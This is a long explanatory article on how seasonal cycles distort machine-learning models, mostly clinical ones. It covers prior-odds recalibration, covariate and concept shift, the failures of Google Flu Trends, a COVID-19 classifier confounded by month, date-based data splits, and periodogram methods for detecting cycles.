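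The training prior odds can be wrong too, because developers often change the class mix on purpose so that a model sees enough rare cases. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained with five controls for every case, although delirium affected only 2.2% of patients at one of their hospitals. They then recalibrated the models. Otherwise, the predicted odds of delirium there would have been about nine times too high, and the prior odds to put into the rule would have been those of the altered training set.

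When a general-purpose model classifies without task-specific training, there is no training set to take the prior from. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) compares the implicit priors of such models with the true class shares, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance was at most 0.033 on CLINC150, a dataset of user requests, but 0.17 to 0.38 on the financial-sentiment dataset FPB and 0.23 to 0.27 on the hate-speech dataset HateXplain. On data like the last two, an operator who assumed that the implicit prior matched the true class shares would start the correction from the wrong prior.

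### Why the ranking can look stable

Multiplying every patient's odds by the same number doesn't change their ranking, so the correction doesn't affect AUROC. Under the bell-curve assumption, the invented model's AUROC is 0.93 in both January and June.

The fixed model would be poorly calibrated in June, however. It would give patients a 27% chance of flu on average, when 10% have it. The average falls from 50% in the training data because fewer patients arrive with typical flu symptoms, but this is only a little over half the drop needed. Any threshold that relies on these probabilities would then be in the wrong place.

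Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured these effects on 30 medical image tasks, including X-rays, endoscopy and microscopy. They name season as one common cause of such shifts. For each task they trained a neural network and tested it on a set with equal numbers of each class. They then resampled other test images to make the most common class up to ten times as frequent as the rarest, which is close to the 90-to-10 split at the invented clinic.

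Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance, while AUROC was unaffected. The thresholds that worked best on the balanced images were no longer the best for the resampled ones. Without recalibration, accuracy differed from its value on the balanced set by up to 0.18, and the F1 score, which combines positive predictive value with sensitivity, by up to 0.46.

Recalibrating with the new prevalences reduced the expected cost of the models' decisions by 25% on average. Temperature scaling, a popular method that multiplies all the scores by one factor, was not enough because it cannot move predictions toward one class. Of 53 studies that used the same datasets, Godau and colleagues found only one that explicitly mentioned recalibration.

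Godau and colleagues created the shifts by resampling, so the images within each class stayed the same. The 25% is therefore what a correction can achieve when label shift holds exactly, and it may achieve less in a real winter.

Poor calibration does not always lead to worse decisions. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues trained models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals and tested them on later years. AUROC did not differ significantly between years for any model. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but the models' net benefit did not change significantly at the thresholds of interest. Net benefit counts correct alerts and subtracts false ones, weighted according to the threshold. The study compared whole years, so errors in opposite directions in winter and summer could have canceled out.

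### Harm that a change of odds cannot repair

Under covariate shift, applying the prior-odds rule makes good predictions worse. Suppose a model correctly gives elderly patients with broken hips a 60% chance of needing surgery and all other injured patients a 20% chance. Elderly hip patients are normally 20% of the total, so 28% of all patients need surgery. In an icy January they are 40%, and the share of all patients needing surgery rises to 36%.

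The model's predictions are still right for both groups, and their average has risen to 36% without any correction. An operator who saw only the higher rate of surgery and applied the rule would raise the predictions from 60% to 68% and from 20% to 27%. The average prediction would then be 43%, because the correction counts the same change twice.

Covariate shift also harms a fixed model by sending it more of the patients it handles badly. If a model is right for 90% of younger patients and 75% of elderly ones, doubling the elderly share from 20% to 40% lowers accuracy from 87% to 84%. Only a model that is better at elderly patients can recover those three points.

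With concept shift, the rule can correct the average prediction and still be wrong for every patient. Suppose a model trained in December predicts a 2% risk of an asthma attack for everyone. Half the patients have a pollen allergy, and in May their risk rises to 10% while the others' stays at 2%. The overall rate is then 6%, so the rule raises every prediction to 6%. That is three times the true risk for patients without the allergy and only 60% of the true risk for those with it.

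A model of COVID-19 deaths failed in a similar way on real data, although pandemic waves are not seasons. *Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality* follows 1,618 patients in Barcelona through three waves. Observed mortality within 45 days hardly changed, at 20.1%, 21.0% and 19.4%, but average predicted mortality rose from 18.1% to 22.5% and then 23.5%. The change in calibration was statistically significant, but the fall in AUROC from 0.837 to 0.789 was not.

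Because mortality was nearly constant, the prior-odds rule would have barely changed these predictions. The model predicted a higher risk of death for the later patients, but they did not die more often. Better treatment is a plausible explanation, and would be a concept shift.

### What tests across seasons and hours have found

Measured effects range from severe losses to none. Some of the largest come from satellite images. In *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection*, Romaszewski, Drejer and colleagues (2026) trained models to find buildings around Warsaw in images from 65 dates between 2019 and 2025. They selected one model for each calendar month, each trained on a single image, and tested all twelve on images from every month.

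Each model's score is its intersection over union (IoU), the area that the model and the reference map both mark as building divided by the area that either marks. A perfect map scores 1. On atmospherically corrected images, the August model had a median IoU of 0.427 on August images, while the December model had 0.174 on December images. In 10 of the 12 months, the model selected for that month did best. Any pairing of a May-to-August model with May-to-August images worked about equally well, with scores of 0.39 to 0.44.

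The seasons change how buildings look but not how common they are, so there is no shift in prevalence to correct here. Summer vegetation contrasts with roofs, while in winter the low sun casts long shadows and snow covers some scenes. The seasonal decline was greatest in suburbs and villages, where a house may be smaller than one 10-meter pixel.

The December result partly reflects the training image, which happened to show snow. When Romaszewski and colleagues first selected the model, it scored 0.422 on a separate area of that image. Its score fell to 0.174 on the test areas across all the December images, about half of which had snow. The August model scored 0.425 and 0.427 in the same two tests. December images are therefore readable, but one December can look very different from another, so a model that matches the calendar month may still not match the conditions.

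*SSL4Eco* (2025) tested models on BioMassters, a dataset for estimating forest biomass from satellite images. Every model did worse on snow-covered winter images than on summer ones.

The seasons change both how sea ice looks and the mix of ice types. *IceBench* (2025) trained two kinds of neural network on Arctic radar images and other data from one season at a time, then tested them on all four seasons. Scores dropped sharply in some seasons the models had not been trained on. The paper attributes the drops mainly to the change in the mix of ice types. For instance, young ice dominates in winter, and a model trained on summer data has seen little of it. Features such as melt ponds, which are also rare in much of the training data, made the task harder.

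The pattern had exceptions. Models trained on winter data did best in spring, when the mix of ice types was similar to that in their training data. A model trained on all seasons performed more consistently than the seasonal ones, but it also had more training data, which may explain part of its advantage. The test set had only 20 files across all seasons and regions, so a few unusual scenes could have changed the results for a single season.

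Wildlife cameras show large shifts that are harder to attribute. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, divided the images from 546 cameras into intervals of about 30 days. They measured the change in the mix of species by adding up the absolute changes in each species' share from one interval to the next. The total is 0 if the shares stay the same and 2 if the two intervals have no species in common. One camera averaged 0.77 and another 0.12. On the same scale, the change at the invented clinic between January and June would be 1.6.

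On a sample of 20 cameras, models trained on a camera's past images and tested on the next interval averaged 82.2% accuracy. Models that also trained on images from the later intervals reached 90.4%. The eight-point gap probably overstates the harm from shift, because the second group had more training images. The test sets contained equal numbers of each species, so a change in prevalence could not have lowered the scores directly. Jeon and colleagues name seasons, weather, plant growth and migration as causes but do not separate their effects.

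Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) found in *WILDS*, a benchmark of distribution shifts, that nightfall did not harm a model trained on driving images. The model identified which of nine kinds of object, such as cars, bicycles and traffic lights, appeared in each picture. About half of the 64,993 training images showed daytime scenes. Accuracy was 87.1% on a similar mixture of day and night, and 89.7% on a test set with no daytime images.

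This is partly because the model had been trained on tens of thousands of night images, and partly because the task was easy. Koh and colleagues point out that recognizing tail lights is simpler than drawing an accurate box around a car at night, and they cite two studies in which night images reduced performance on harder tasks. *Satellite Image Time Series Semantic Change Detection* (2024) likewise found that a shift in time barely affected a model's ability to label land cover but clearly reduced its ability to detect changes.

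A higher score at night doesn't prove that the model is better at night. If fewer pedestrians and bicycles appear after dark, for example, "absent" is the right answer more often, just as "hay fever" is the right diagnosis more often in June. Koh and colleagues did not report this test's score for a model trained only on night images, which would have shown what was achievable.

The largest clinical study of a seasonal adjustment found small gains. Doctors judge a laboratory result by its reference range, which normally stays the same all year even though healthy people's values vary with the season. *Seasonally adjusted laboratory reference intervals* (Muse, Placido and colleagues, 2024) replaced the fixed ranges for 23 tests with ranges that follow a yearly cosine, fitted separately for each combination of test, sex and age group. The data covered 1,421,926 hospital encounters by 561,368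 patients in two Danish regions from 2012 to 2015.

They trained models to recognize 35 cardiovascular diagnoses from the patient's sex and from whether each result was below, within or above its range. With neural networks, seasonal ranges improved AUROC for 24 of the 35 diagnoses. Across four types of model, AUROC improved in 92 of 140 comparisons, though some gains were below 0.1%. The net gains for the neural networks totaled 14%, or about 0.4 points per diagnosis if that figure is a sum over all 35. AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple rules, had a net loss of 5.9%. Recognition of acute endocarditis got worse with all four types of model.

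Small gains are unsurprising because, given how the models received the data, a small shift in a range changes the input only for patients whose results lie near its edge. Out-of-range results may also have given the unadjusted models some information about the time of year, which the adjustment would remove.

In the Danish study, Muse and colleagues divided patients at random, so the training and test data both covered every season. They found that ignoring the season in laboratory values makes a model slightly less accurate on average over the year, but they did not measure how much worse a fixed model gets in a particular month.

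None of these six studies of seasons, wildlife cameras and driving fully separates a seasonal effect on a fixed model from a long-term trend. That would require testing one unchanged model in the same seasons over several years and reporting each year separately. Romaszewski and colleagues pooled each month across years, and both of their January images came from 2024, though they did exclude places where buildings had changed.

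Muse and colleagues come closest, because their two versions differ only in an adjustment for the week of the year. However, their cosine has no trend term, and a trend can look like a season when years are pooled. For example, a measurement that rises steadily by 3 units a year is higher in December than in January of the same year. A yearly cosine fitted to several such years has an amplitude of about 1 unit, even though there is no cycle.

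### Estimating the harm from one's own data

An operator who knows a model's sensitivity and specificity can make a first estimate without any new labels, by putting each month's prevalence into the formula for positive predictive value. The estimate is only as good as the assumption of label shift. A fuller estimate needs cases with known outcomes:

1. Collect dated cases from at least two full cycles, leaving out any that the model was trained on. Run the unchanged model on all of them.
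2. For each month of each year, record the prevalence, the average predicted probability, the AUROC and the confusion matrix at the threshold in use. Put a margin of error on every figure. With 200 patients in June and a flu prevalence of 10%, the sensitivity rests on 20 people, and an estimate of 85% could easily be off by 16 points.
3. Compare the model's accuracy with that of always giving the month's more common answer. Then apply the prior-odds rule with the month's true prevalence. Under label shift, the improvement is the most that a prevalence correction could recover. If the predictions get worse, the shift is probably of another kind.
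4. Check calibration again after the correction, separately for groups such as children and the elderly. Where errors remain, train a comparison model on the same season from another year. If it does no better, the cases in that season may simply be harder.
5. Compare each month with the same month in other years, and then with other months of the same year. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* sets out suitable dates for a Scottish model fixed in May 2014, with tests in May and December of both 2015 and 2016. A difference between the two Mays points to a trend, and a gap between May and December that recurs each year points to a season. If the model predicts events over the following twelve months, every test includes a whole cycle and most of the seasonal effect disappears.

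The last step is to weight each kind of error by the harm it does, because accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm equally. Godau and colleagues recommend expected cost, which multiplies the rate of each kind of error by its cost and by the prevalence of the true class, and adds up the results.

Suppose missing a case of flu does the invented clinic five times as much harm as a false flu call. The best threshold for a calibrated probability is then one in six. With the bell-curve scores, a fixed model using that threshold would do as much harm as 197 false flu calls per 1,000 patients in January and 375 in June. The prior-odds correction would reduce these figures to 88 and 197. The outdated prior odds therefore add the equivalent of 109 false flu calls in January and 178 in June, although they added the same harm in both months when the two errors counted equally.

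## Choosing training and test data that cover the cycle

A model can score well by learning the time of year instead of the condition it is meant to detect. Suppose flu accounts for 90% of a clinic's patients throughout the winter half of the year and 10% throughout the summer half. A model that uses only the date would predict a 90% chance of flu for every winter patient and a 10% chance for every summer patient.

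Over the whole year, this model has an AUROC of 0.90. For a randomly chosen flu patient and hay fever patient, the chance that the flu patient came in winter and the hay fever patient in summer is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the model ranks such pairs correctly. The chance that both came in the same half of the year is 0.18. Their scores are then equal, which counts as half a success and brings the total to 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Among patients who arrive in the same week, the AUROC is only 0.5.

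A model can reasonably use the date to predict flu, because the odds of flu change with the season. Using the date becomes a mistake when the link between date and disease in the training data will not recur, or when users believe that the score reflects symptoms. Season is then a confounder, a factor that makes two things rise and fall together by influencing both, even if neither affects the other. If the same seasonal curve explains 90% of the variance in each of two series, and the rest is unrelated, their correlation is √0.9 × √0.9 = 0.9.

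### How Google Flu Trends selected its searches

Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, estimated the current level of flu-like illness from Google searches. Its estimates lagged by about a day, compared with one to two weeks for the CDC's figures.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe the method. They took the 50 million most common US search queries and calculated each one's weekly share of all searches. They then tested every query separately as a predictor of CDC's figures in nine regions, using the model

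logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

Here P is the share of outpatient visits for flu-like illness, Q is the query's share of searches, and logit is the logarithm of the odds. Ginsberg and colleagues scored each query by how well it estimated P in weeks left out of the fit. They then combined the highest-scoring queries and found that the top 45 together gave the best match.

The selection used no information about what a query meant, so a search unrelated to flu could score well if it peaked in winter. Google classed all of the top 45 queries as related to flu or similar illnesses. Of the next 55, 19 had nothing to do with flu, and these made up more than half of the 55 queries' search volume. They included searches about high school basketball, a winter sport, which were left out only because they ranked too low. The fit worsened sharply after the 81st query, "oscar nominations".

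The data made such coincidences likely. The 128 weeks in nine regions gave 1,152 data points, but they came from only four winters. Requiring a query to match the data in all nine regions made chance matches rarer, but it could not exclude every query about other things that happen each winter. CDC also supplied no regional figures outside the flu season, so Google left those weeks out of the fit, and a query's errors in summer did not lower its ranking.

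The target was also a mixture, since flu-like illness includes other infections. Searches about bronchitis could therefore help predict the target without measuring flu.

Google tested the final model on unseen data, mainly from the 2007–08 flu season, and found an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. But this was another winter epidemic, so a search term that merely peaked every winter could have passed the same test.

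### An epidemic at the wrong time of year

The H1N1 pandemic reached the United States in spring 2009, causing a flu wave outside winter for the first time since Google's data began. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) compared Google's flu estimates with CDC's figures. The correlation was 0.91 before the pandemic, 0.29 between late March and early August 2009, and 0.92 in the autumn wave.

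The model also underestimated the size of the spring wave. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, found that Google's estimate of illness above the normal seasonal baseline was about 3% of the excess in CDC's data. Yet they calculated an R² of 0.91 for the same wave. Cook and colleagues had left out two weeks of intense media coverage, which may explain part of the difference. R² can also be high when the estimates are far too low, because correlation measures whether two series move together and ignores their scale.

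The mix of queries helps explain the failure. Searches about flu complications, such as pneumonia, and their symptoms made up 48% of the original model's search volume, related diseases such as strep throat 16%, and antibiotics 12%. Queries containing the word "flu" made up only 2%. During the pandemic, searches for "symptoms of flu" still matched the CDC's figures, but searches for symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia were too low.

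The original model therefore partly measured winter chest infections. Season explains only part of the shortfall, because bronchitis and pneumonia searches also fell short in the autumn wave. Cook and colleagues suggest that the new strain's complications and changes in when people sought care may also have contributed.

Google replaced the model in September 2009, adding the first months of the pandemic to the training data. The new version used about 160 queries instead of about 40, and 72% of them contained the word "flu". Its correlation with CDC's figures in the spring wave was 0.95, but that wave was in its training data. The autumn wave was a better test because most of it came after the training data ended. The correlation in that wave was 0.99, although Olson and colleagues found that the model captured only 74% of the excess illness.

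### Overestimates, revisions and closure

The next large errors were overestimates. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, Google estimated that 10.6% of outpatient visits were for flu-like illness, while CDC's data peaked at 6.1%. By Olson and colleagues' measure, Google's estimates also put the start of the epidemic eight weeks too early and its peak three weeks too late.

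Google blamed heavy news coverage of flu. *Google Disease Trends*, by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, argues that the coverage led worried people to search for the illness. The system already removed sudden spikes, which usually lasted three to seven days, but it could not detect a surge that lasted all season. Google also had not retrained the model since 2009.

Google's figures for the worst week, in January 2013, suggest how much each problem contributed. The live model's estimate was 10.56%, against 4.52% in the CDC's data. Retraining the same model on data from 2003 to 2012 would have lowered the estimate to 8.21%, removing about two-fifths of the error. Elastic Net, a method that gives each query its own weight and keeps the weights small, would have given 5.82%. Google made these comparisons after the season, so they probably overstate how well the alternatives would have done.

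Lazer and colleagues doubt the media explanation. They think it unlikely that flu got more coverage in 2012–13 than during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 or the 2009 pandemic. The estimates were also already about 65% too high in the first week of 2012. They attribute the errors partly to changes in Google's search engine and partly to Google's decision not to use recent CDC reports.

Either cause would be a concept shift, since the same number of searches came to indicate less illness. Neither is seasonal, so the overestimates are a different failure from the one in spring 2009, when an epidemic arrived outside the usual season.

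In 2013, Google revised Flu Trends to reduce the influence of spikes in media coverage and to use Elastic Net. The next season, its estimates were too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and the estimated peak was about 30% too high. In October 2014, *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (Stefansen, 2014) announced a model that would take in CDC data as the season progressed, and Google ran it for one season.

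In August 2015, Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* that it would stop maintaining the website and give its data to research groups, including CDC. Google told the news site MobiHealthNews (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*) that the closure did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data, though many people connected it with the errors.

### The defense of search data

Ginsberg and colleagues had presented Google Flu Trends as a supplement to ordinary surveillance, and it performed much better in that role. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (2019), Kandula and Shaman corrected each week's estimate with a model that also used the previous three weeks of CDC data and Google estimates. The correction reduced the mean squared error by 44% over four seasons and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were also more accurate than CDC's own first figures,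 which are incomplete because some clinics report late.

Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, also found that adding Google's estimates to a model based on past flu levels reduced the average error on new data by 16% to 53%. Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015), who included members of Google's own team, took the same approach in *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*, adding past flu data to a better selection of queries.

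Selecting queries by meaning is a more direct remedy for confounding. Wojcik, Bijral and colleagues (2021), in *Survey data and human computation for improved flu tracking*, linked people's searches to a survey of their symptoms. Trained coders then picked out the queries that someone with flu might make and rejected others, such as "Obama sore throat". After weighting the searches to match the population, the team got a forecast error of 0.234, compared with 0.261 for a seasonal model that used only past illness. The gain is modest, but the comparison model already had a seasonal term, so searches that tracked only the time of year would add little to it.

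The quality of the search data also matters. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, forecast US flu hospitalizations one week ahead from October 2022 to April 2024. Adding raw Google Trends data to a model of past hospitalizations increased the mean squared error by 54% nationally and 22% across the states, and improved the forecasts in only four locations.

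Google Trends reports a zero when a search is too rare, which is part of the problem. For 161 flu-related terms, the share of zeros rose from 64% to 84% in two weeks of February 2024, probably because Google changed its algorithm. Djorno and colleagues grouped rare queries with similar patterns, smoothed the noisy series using only past values, and removed long-term trends. With these adjustments, search data reduced the error by 58% nationally and 24% across the states.

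The state result is statistically strong, but the national one was significant on only one of two tests. The baseline also had no seasonal term, and removing a long-term trend does not remove an annual cycle, so some of the improvement could have come from searches that only indicated the time of year.

### A COVID-19 classifier that used the month

The same confounding can affect a model that diagnoses individual patients. *A vital sign-based prediction algorithm for differentiating COVID-19 versus seasonal influenza* (Yanamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained to tell the two infections apart at West Virginia University hospitals. The data covered 747 patients with COVID-19 and 1,223 with flu, and the inputs included temperature, heart rate, age, the reason for the visit and the month.

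Yanamala and colleagues report that the flu cases came from winter 2019 and the COVID-19 cases from spring to autumn 2020, so the month alone could separate most of the patients by disease. They had reduced each date to a month number to capture the seasonal effects of flu, so the data no longer showed that the two groups came from different years.

The team set aside a random 20% of the data for testing, and the model reached an AUROC of 0.988. The test patients had the same link between month and disease as the training patients, so this test could not reveal the problem. When the team removed the month, the AUROC fell to 0.84.

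It is hard to tell from that figure how useful the other inputs are. A model trained without the month might do better than 0.84, since it would learn to rely on the other inputs. But some of those, such as the reason for the visit, may also have changed between 2019 and 2020, in which case even 0.84 would be too high. Flu patients did differ clinically, with a higher average temperature, a faster heart rate and an average age 14 years lower.

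Yanamala and colleagues expected their models to work when COVID-19 and flu circulated together. They cite a model with an AUROC of 0.973 that, they write, did not rely on the time of presentation, but their results section lists the month among the model's most informative inputs. The model was also tested only on separating patients who tested positive for COVID-19 from those who tested negative, and included no flu group. That AUROC is therefore poor evidence that vital signs can tell COVID-19 from flu.

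Their other checks are more relevant but still incomplete. Performance was similar when they replaced the month with the season, but the season preserves most of the same information. They also report similar results for patients grouped by season, and robust performance within a single month, such as January. However, the COVID-19 cases began in March 2020 in the hospital data and in February 2020 in the external data, so the January comparison they describe was not possible in either dataset.

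The external test used records from other US healthcare organizations, dated February to mid-August 2020, and gave an AUROC of 0.928. Most of the flu cases probably came from the first weeks of that period, so the month could have helped the model there too. A convincing test would use a winter in which both infections were common.

### How many cycles to collect

For an annual cycle, four years of data is a reasonable minimum, with two for training and two for measuring the seasonal effect on unseen cases. Three years leaves only one for testing, which makes it hard to tell a bad season from a trend.

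More years also make it likelier that the data include an unusually early or late season. If n past seasons and the next one are equally likely to fall in any order of peak date, the chance that the next peak is earlier or later than all the others is

2 / (n + 1).

That is 67% after two seasons, 40% after four and 20% after nine. A trend toward earlier peaks would make these figures too optimistic. Treatments, tests and recording practices also change over time, so an operator may want to give the oldest years less weight in training and keep them mainly as test cases for unusual seasons.

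Training and test data should cover whole cycles. At the invented clinic, 18 months of data starting in October would include two winters and one summer, so flu would make up 63% of the cases, compared with 50% over a full year.

Covering daily and weekly cycles takes much less time, since a month contains about 30 days and four weeks. But a month of spring data cannot show whether the daily pattern differs in winter.

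### Balancing the seasons

Even data that cover complete years can be unbalanced across seasons. US flu tests, for example, are concentrated in winter, so a model fitted to all of the results would mostly learn to perform well in winter.

One remedy is to weight each case by 1 divided by the number of cases in its month, so that all months count equally. Very large weights make the model sensitive to a few unusual summer patients, so collecting more summer cases is better where possible.

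A model can still use the season as a shortcut when every month has equal weight. To prevent this, the developer can match the classes by date, for example by pairing every flu patient with a patient from the same week who does not have flu. Half of the patients in each week then have flu, so the date carries no information about the diagnosis, and the model has to learn from differences between patients who arrived in the same week.

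Matching also removes the real seasonal change in prevalence. The developer can restore it with the prior-odds rule, in a separate step that an operator can inspect and update.

Weighting and matching cannot fix data in which the classes never occur in the same period. If all the flu patients came in one winter and all the COVID-19 patients came after it, there are no pairs to match, and the developer needs new data.

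### Splitting by date

A random split puts patients from the same weeks in both the training and the test data. The test then measures how well the model performs in the period its training data covers, but a deployed model has to work on later data.

A split by date trains the model on earlier cases and tests it on later ones. For flu, early July is a good dividing date because few cases would be separated from the rest of their epidemic. If the outcome takes 30 days to record, the developer should leave a gap of at least 30 days before the test period. The developer should also keep all of a patient's records on the same side of the split, or report results separately for new patients.

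Every step that learns from data, including choosing inputs, smoothing and calculating averages, should use only the training data. Djorno and colleagues criticize earlier studies of search data for smoothing each series with values from later weeks, which a real forecaster would not have had at the time.

### Testing on a whole unseen cycle

A three-month pilot can make a model look better or worse than it would over a full year, because positive predictive value changes with the season. If a model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity screened all US emergency patients for flu, 62% of its flags would be correct in late December 2025 but only about 2% the following July.

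A summer pilot also includes too few flu cases to measure sensitivity well. Among 10,000 emergency patients, about 10 would have flu in July, compared with about 830 in late December.

The season can also make a useless model look effective. In 2025, flu's share of US emergency visits peaked in the week ending February 1. A hospital that introduced a model that week and counted missed flu cases until the end of April would have seen the number fall even if the model had no effect. Comparing with the same months of the previous year helps, but the flu peak can shift by weeks from one year to the next. A better comparison is with similar wards or hospitals that did not use the model during the same weeks.

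Testing on a full year avoids these errors, but Google Flu Trends passed such a test and then failed in an epidemic with different timing. A developer should therefore also look for data in which the condition peaks at a different time of year. For flu, this includes data from the 2022–23 season, which came early, and from hospitals in the southern hemisphere.

Two cheap checks can help to find a seasonal shortcut before deployment:

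- Train a second model on the date alone. If its score is close to that of the full model, the full model's score says little about its use of symptoms.
- Add an input that follows the season but has no connection with the condition, such as searches for basketball. If the selection procedure keeps it, other inputs may have passed for the same reason.

Even with the date deleted, a model can infer the season from other inputs that may follow it, such as outdoor temperature, the reason for a visit or the number of patients waiting.

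### Reporting results by season

A single annual score hides both poor performance in one season and a model's reliance on a seasonal shortcut. Developers should therefore publish month-by-month figures, which operators also need to estimate the harm a cycle causes. They should report each year separately, because averaging a year when the season came early with one when it came late can hide the errors in both.

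A developer can calculate the AUROC using only pairs of patients from the same week, then average the weekly figures, weighting each by its number of pairs. The date-only model at the invented clinic has an AUROC of 0.90 for the year but 0.5 by this measure. If the two figures differ greatly, much of a model's apparent skill comes from differences between weeks.

### When shared records lose their dates

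All of these choices require dates, which hospitals often remove or alter before they share records. Under the "safe harbor" method in US privacy rules, a hospital must delete every part of a patient's dates except the year. The records then show long-term trends but not seasons.

Another method moves all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days. The intervals between events stay correct, but patients who came in the same week may now appear months apart. If the offsets are spread evenly over a window of W days, the amplitude of an annual cosine shrinks by the factor

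sin(πW/365) / (πW/365).

Offsets of up to 30 days in either direction leave 96% of the cycle's amplitude, those of up to 90 days leave about 65%, and those of up to half a year remove the cycle completely. Offsets flatten a narrow peak more than a cosine. Even offsets of up to 30 days would spread a one-week surge over about two months.

MIMIC-III, a database of records from a Boston hospital, gives each patient shifted dates between 2100 and 2200 that preserve the time of day, the day of the week and the approximate season. Researchers can therefore study an average winter but cannot tell which winter a patient came in. Patients from the 2009 flu pandemic are mixed with those from ordinary flu seasons, and splitting training and test data by the shifted dates does not separate earlier patients from later ones.

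MIMIC-IV also shifts each patient's dates separately, but it gives a three-year range for the real date. Researchers can use this range to roughly separate older patients from newer ones, but not to test on one particular unseen year. The shifted month may not be the real one, which researchers can check by plotting flu diagnoses by shifted month. If there is no winter peak, the season has probably been lost.

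A hospital can preserve some of this information by adding seasonal data to each visit before it changes the dates. It could add the local pollen count or the share of local flu tests that were positive, or label the visit with its flu season and the number of weeks since that season began. Exact values can reveal the original week, so the hospital may need to round them or restrict access to the records.

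## Finding the period, and why it may not be known in advance

Flu has a yearly cycle and phone charging has a daily one, so an operator can guess those periods before looking at any data. The periods of other data streams are harder to guess. In *Learning and Optimization with Seasonal Patterns*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2020) note that most real periods are daily, weekly, monthly or annual, but that it is usually unclear beforehand which is most prominent. They cite a healthcare study that found a surprising weekly cycle on top of the expected daily one.

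### Calendar plots and autocorrelation

The simplest check is to plot the data by calendar position, with one line for each year. Suppose flu accounts for these percentages of a clinic's patients:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 12 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Year 2 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Year 3 | 14 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

Every winter figure is higher than every figure from the other seasons, which suggests an annual cycle. Each year has its own line because averaging the years would blur a peak that came early in one year and late in the next. To look for shorter cycles, the operator can plot the data by hour of the day or day of the week.

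A calendar plot only reveals periods that someone thinks of trying. Autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and a copy of itself shifted by k steps, works for any whole number of steps:

r_k = Σ d_t d_(t+k) / Σ d_t²

Here d_t is the difference between the observation at time t and the mean, and the sum in the numerator runs over all pairs of observations k steps apart. The mean in the table is 6, and the squared differences add up to 200. At a shift of four quarters, the products add up to 92, so r_4 is 0.46. A shift of two quarters pairs winters with summers, and r_2 is −0.71.

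A value of 0.46 is a stronger sign of a yearly pattern than it looks, because only eight of the twelve quarters can be compared with the same quarter a year later. Even a series that repeated perfectly would score only 0.67.

If a series has a cycle, its autocorrelation is high at a shift of one period, and also at two periods, three periods and so on. The shortest shift with high autocorrelation is therefore the best candidate for the period. This excludes very short shifts, because in most series one week resembles the next whether or not there is a cycle.

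### The periodogram

A periodogram measures how strongly a series swings at each frequency f, the number of cycles per unit of time. For n evenly spaced observations Y_t, Chen and colleagues define it as

|ỹ(f)| = |(1/n) Σ Y_t exp(−2πift)|.

The formula multiplies the data by a cosine wave and a sine wave of frequency f. The products add up if the data rise and fall at that frequency, and largely cancel otherwise.

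In the example, the annual cosine wave is 1 in winter, −1 in summer and 0 in between. Multiplying each difference from the mean by the wave's value and adding the results gives 32. The same calculation with the sine wave, which is 1 in spring and −1 in autumn, gives −2. The periodogram at one cycle a year is therefore √(32² + 2²) / 12 = 2.67. The amplitude of the best-fitting annual wave is twice this, or 5.3 percentage points. That wave accounts for 171 of the 200 units of squared variation, or 86%.

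Many records arrive at uneven intervals, because patients miss appointments and clinics close. Astronomers have the same problem with clouds and daylight, and their usual tool is the Lomb–Scargle periodogram:

P(f) = ½ { [Σ d_j cos 2πf(t_j − τ)]² / Σ cos² 2πf(t_j − τ) + [Σ d_j sin 2πf(t_j − τ)]² / Σ sin² 2πf(t_j − τ) }

The times t_j can have any spacing, and the offset τ comes from tan(4πfτ) = Σ sin 4πft_j / Σ cos 4πft_j. In effect, the method fits a wave of each frequency by least squares. The wave reduces the squared variation by 2P(f), which is again 171 in the example.

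A yearly cycle with a narrow peak produces extra peaks in the frequency spectrum, called harmonics, at two, three or more cycles a year, because a single smooth wave can't reproduce the cycle's shape. The harmonic at two cycles a year doesn't indicate a separate six-month cycle unless the calendar plot also has two humps.

A long-term trend adds power at the lowest frequencies, so it is best to subtract it first. But subtracting a moving average that covers much less time than the period removes most of the cycle along with the trend.

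### Testing a peak against chance

Random data produce peaks too. The false alarm probability is the chance that a series with no cycle would have a peak at least as high as the one observed.

Twelve quarterly values give five frequencies to search, leaving out the highest one that quarterly data can represent. The annual wave accounts for 88% of the variation at those five. If the values were independent draws from a bell curve, the chance of a share g or higher at one chosen frequency out of m would be (1 − g)^(m−1), here 0.12⁴ or about 0.0002. Searching all m frequencies raises it to

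m (1 − g)^(m−1),

which is exact when g is above one half. For the example this is about 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Independent frequencies are harder to count when sampling is uneven. Baluev (2007), in *Assessing statistical significance of periodogram peaks*, derived a formula for an upper limit on the false alarm probability in such cases. A slower alternative is to shuffle the values among the dates a thousand times and count how often the highest peak in the shuffled data exceeds the highest peak in the real data.

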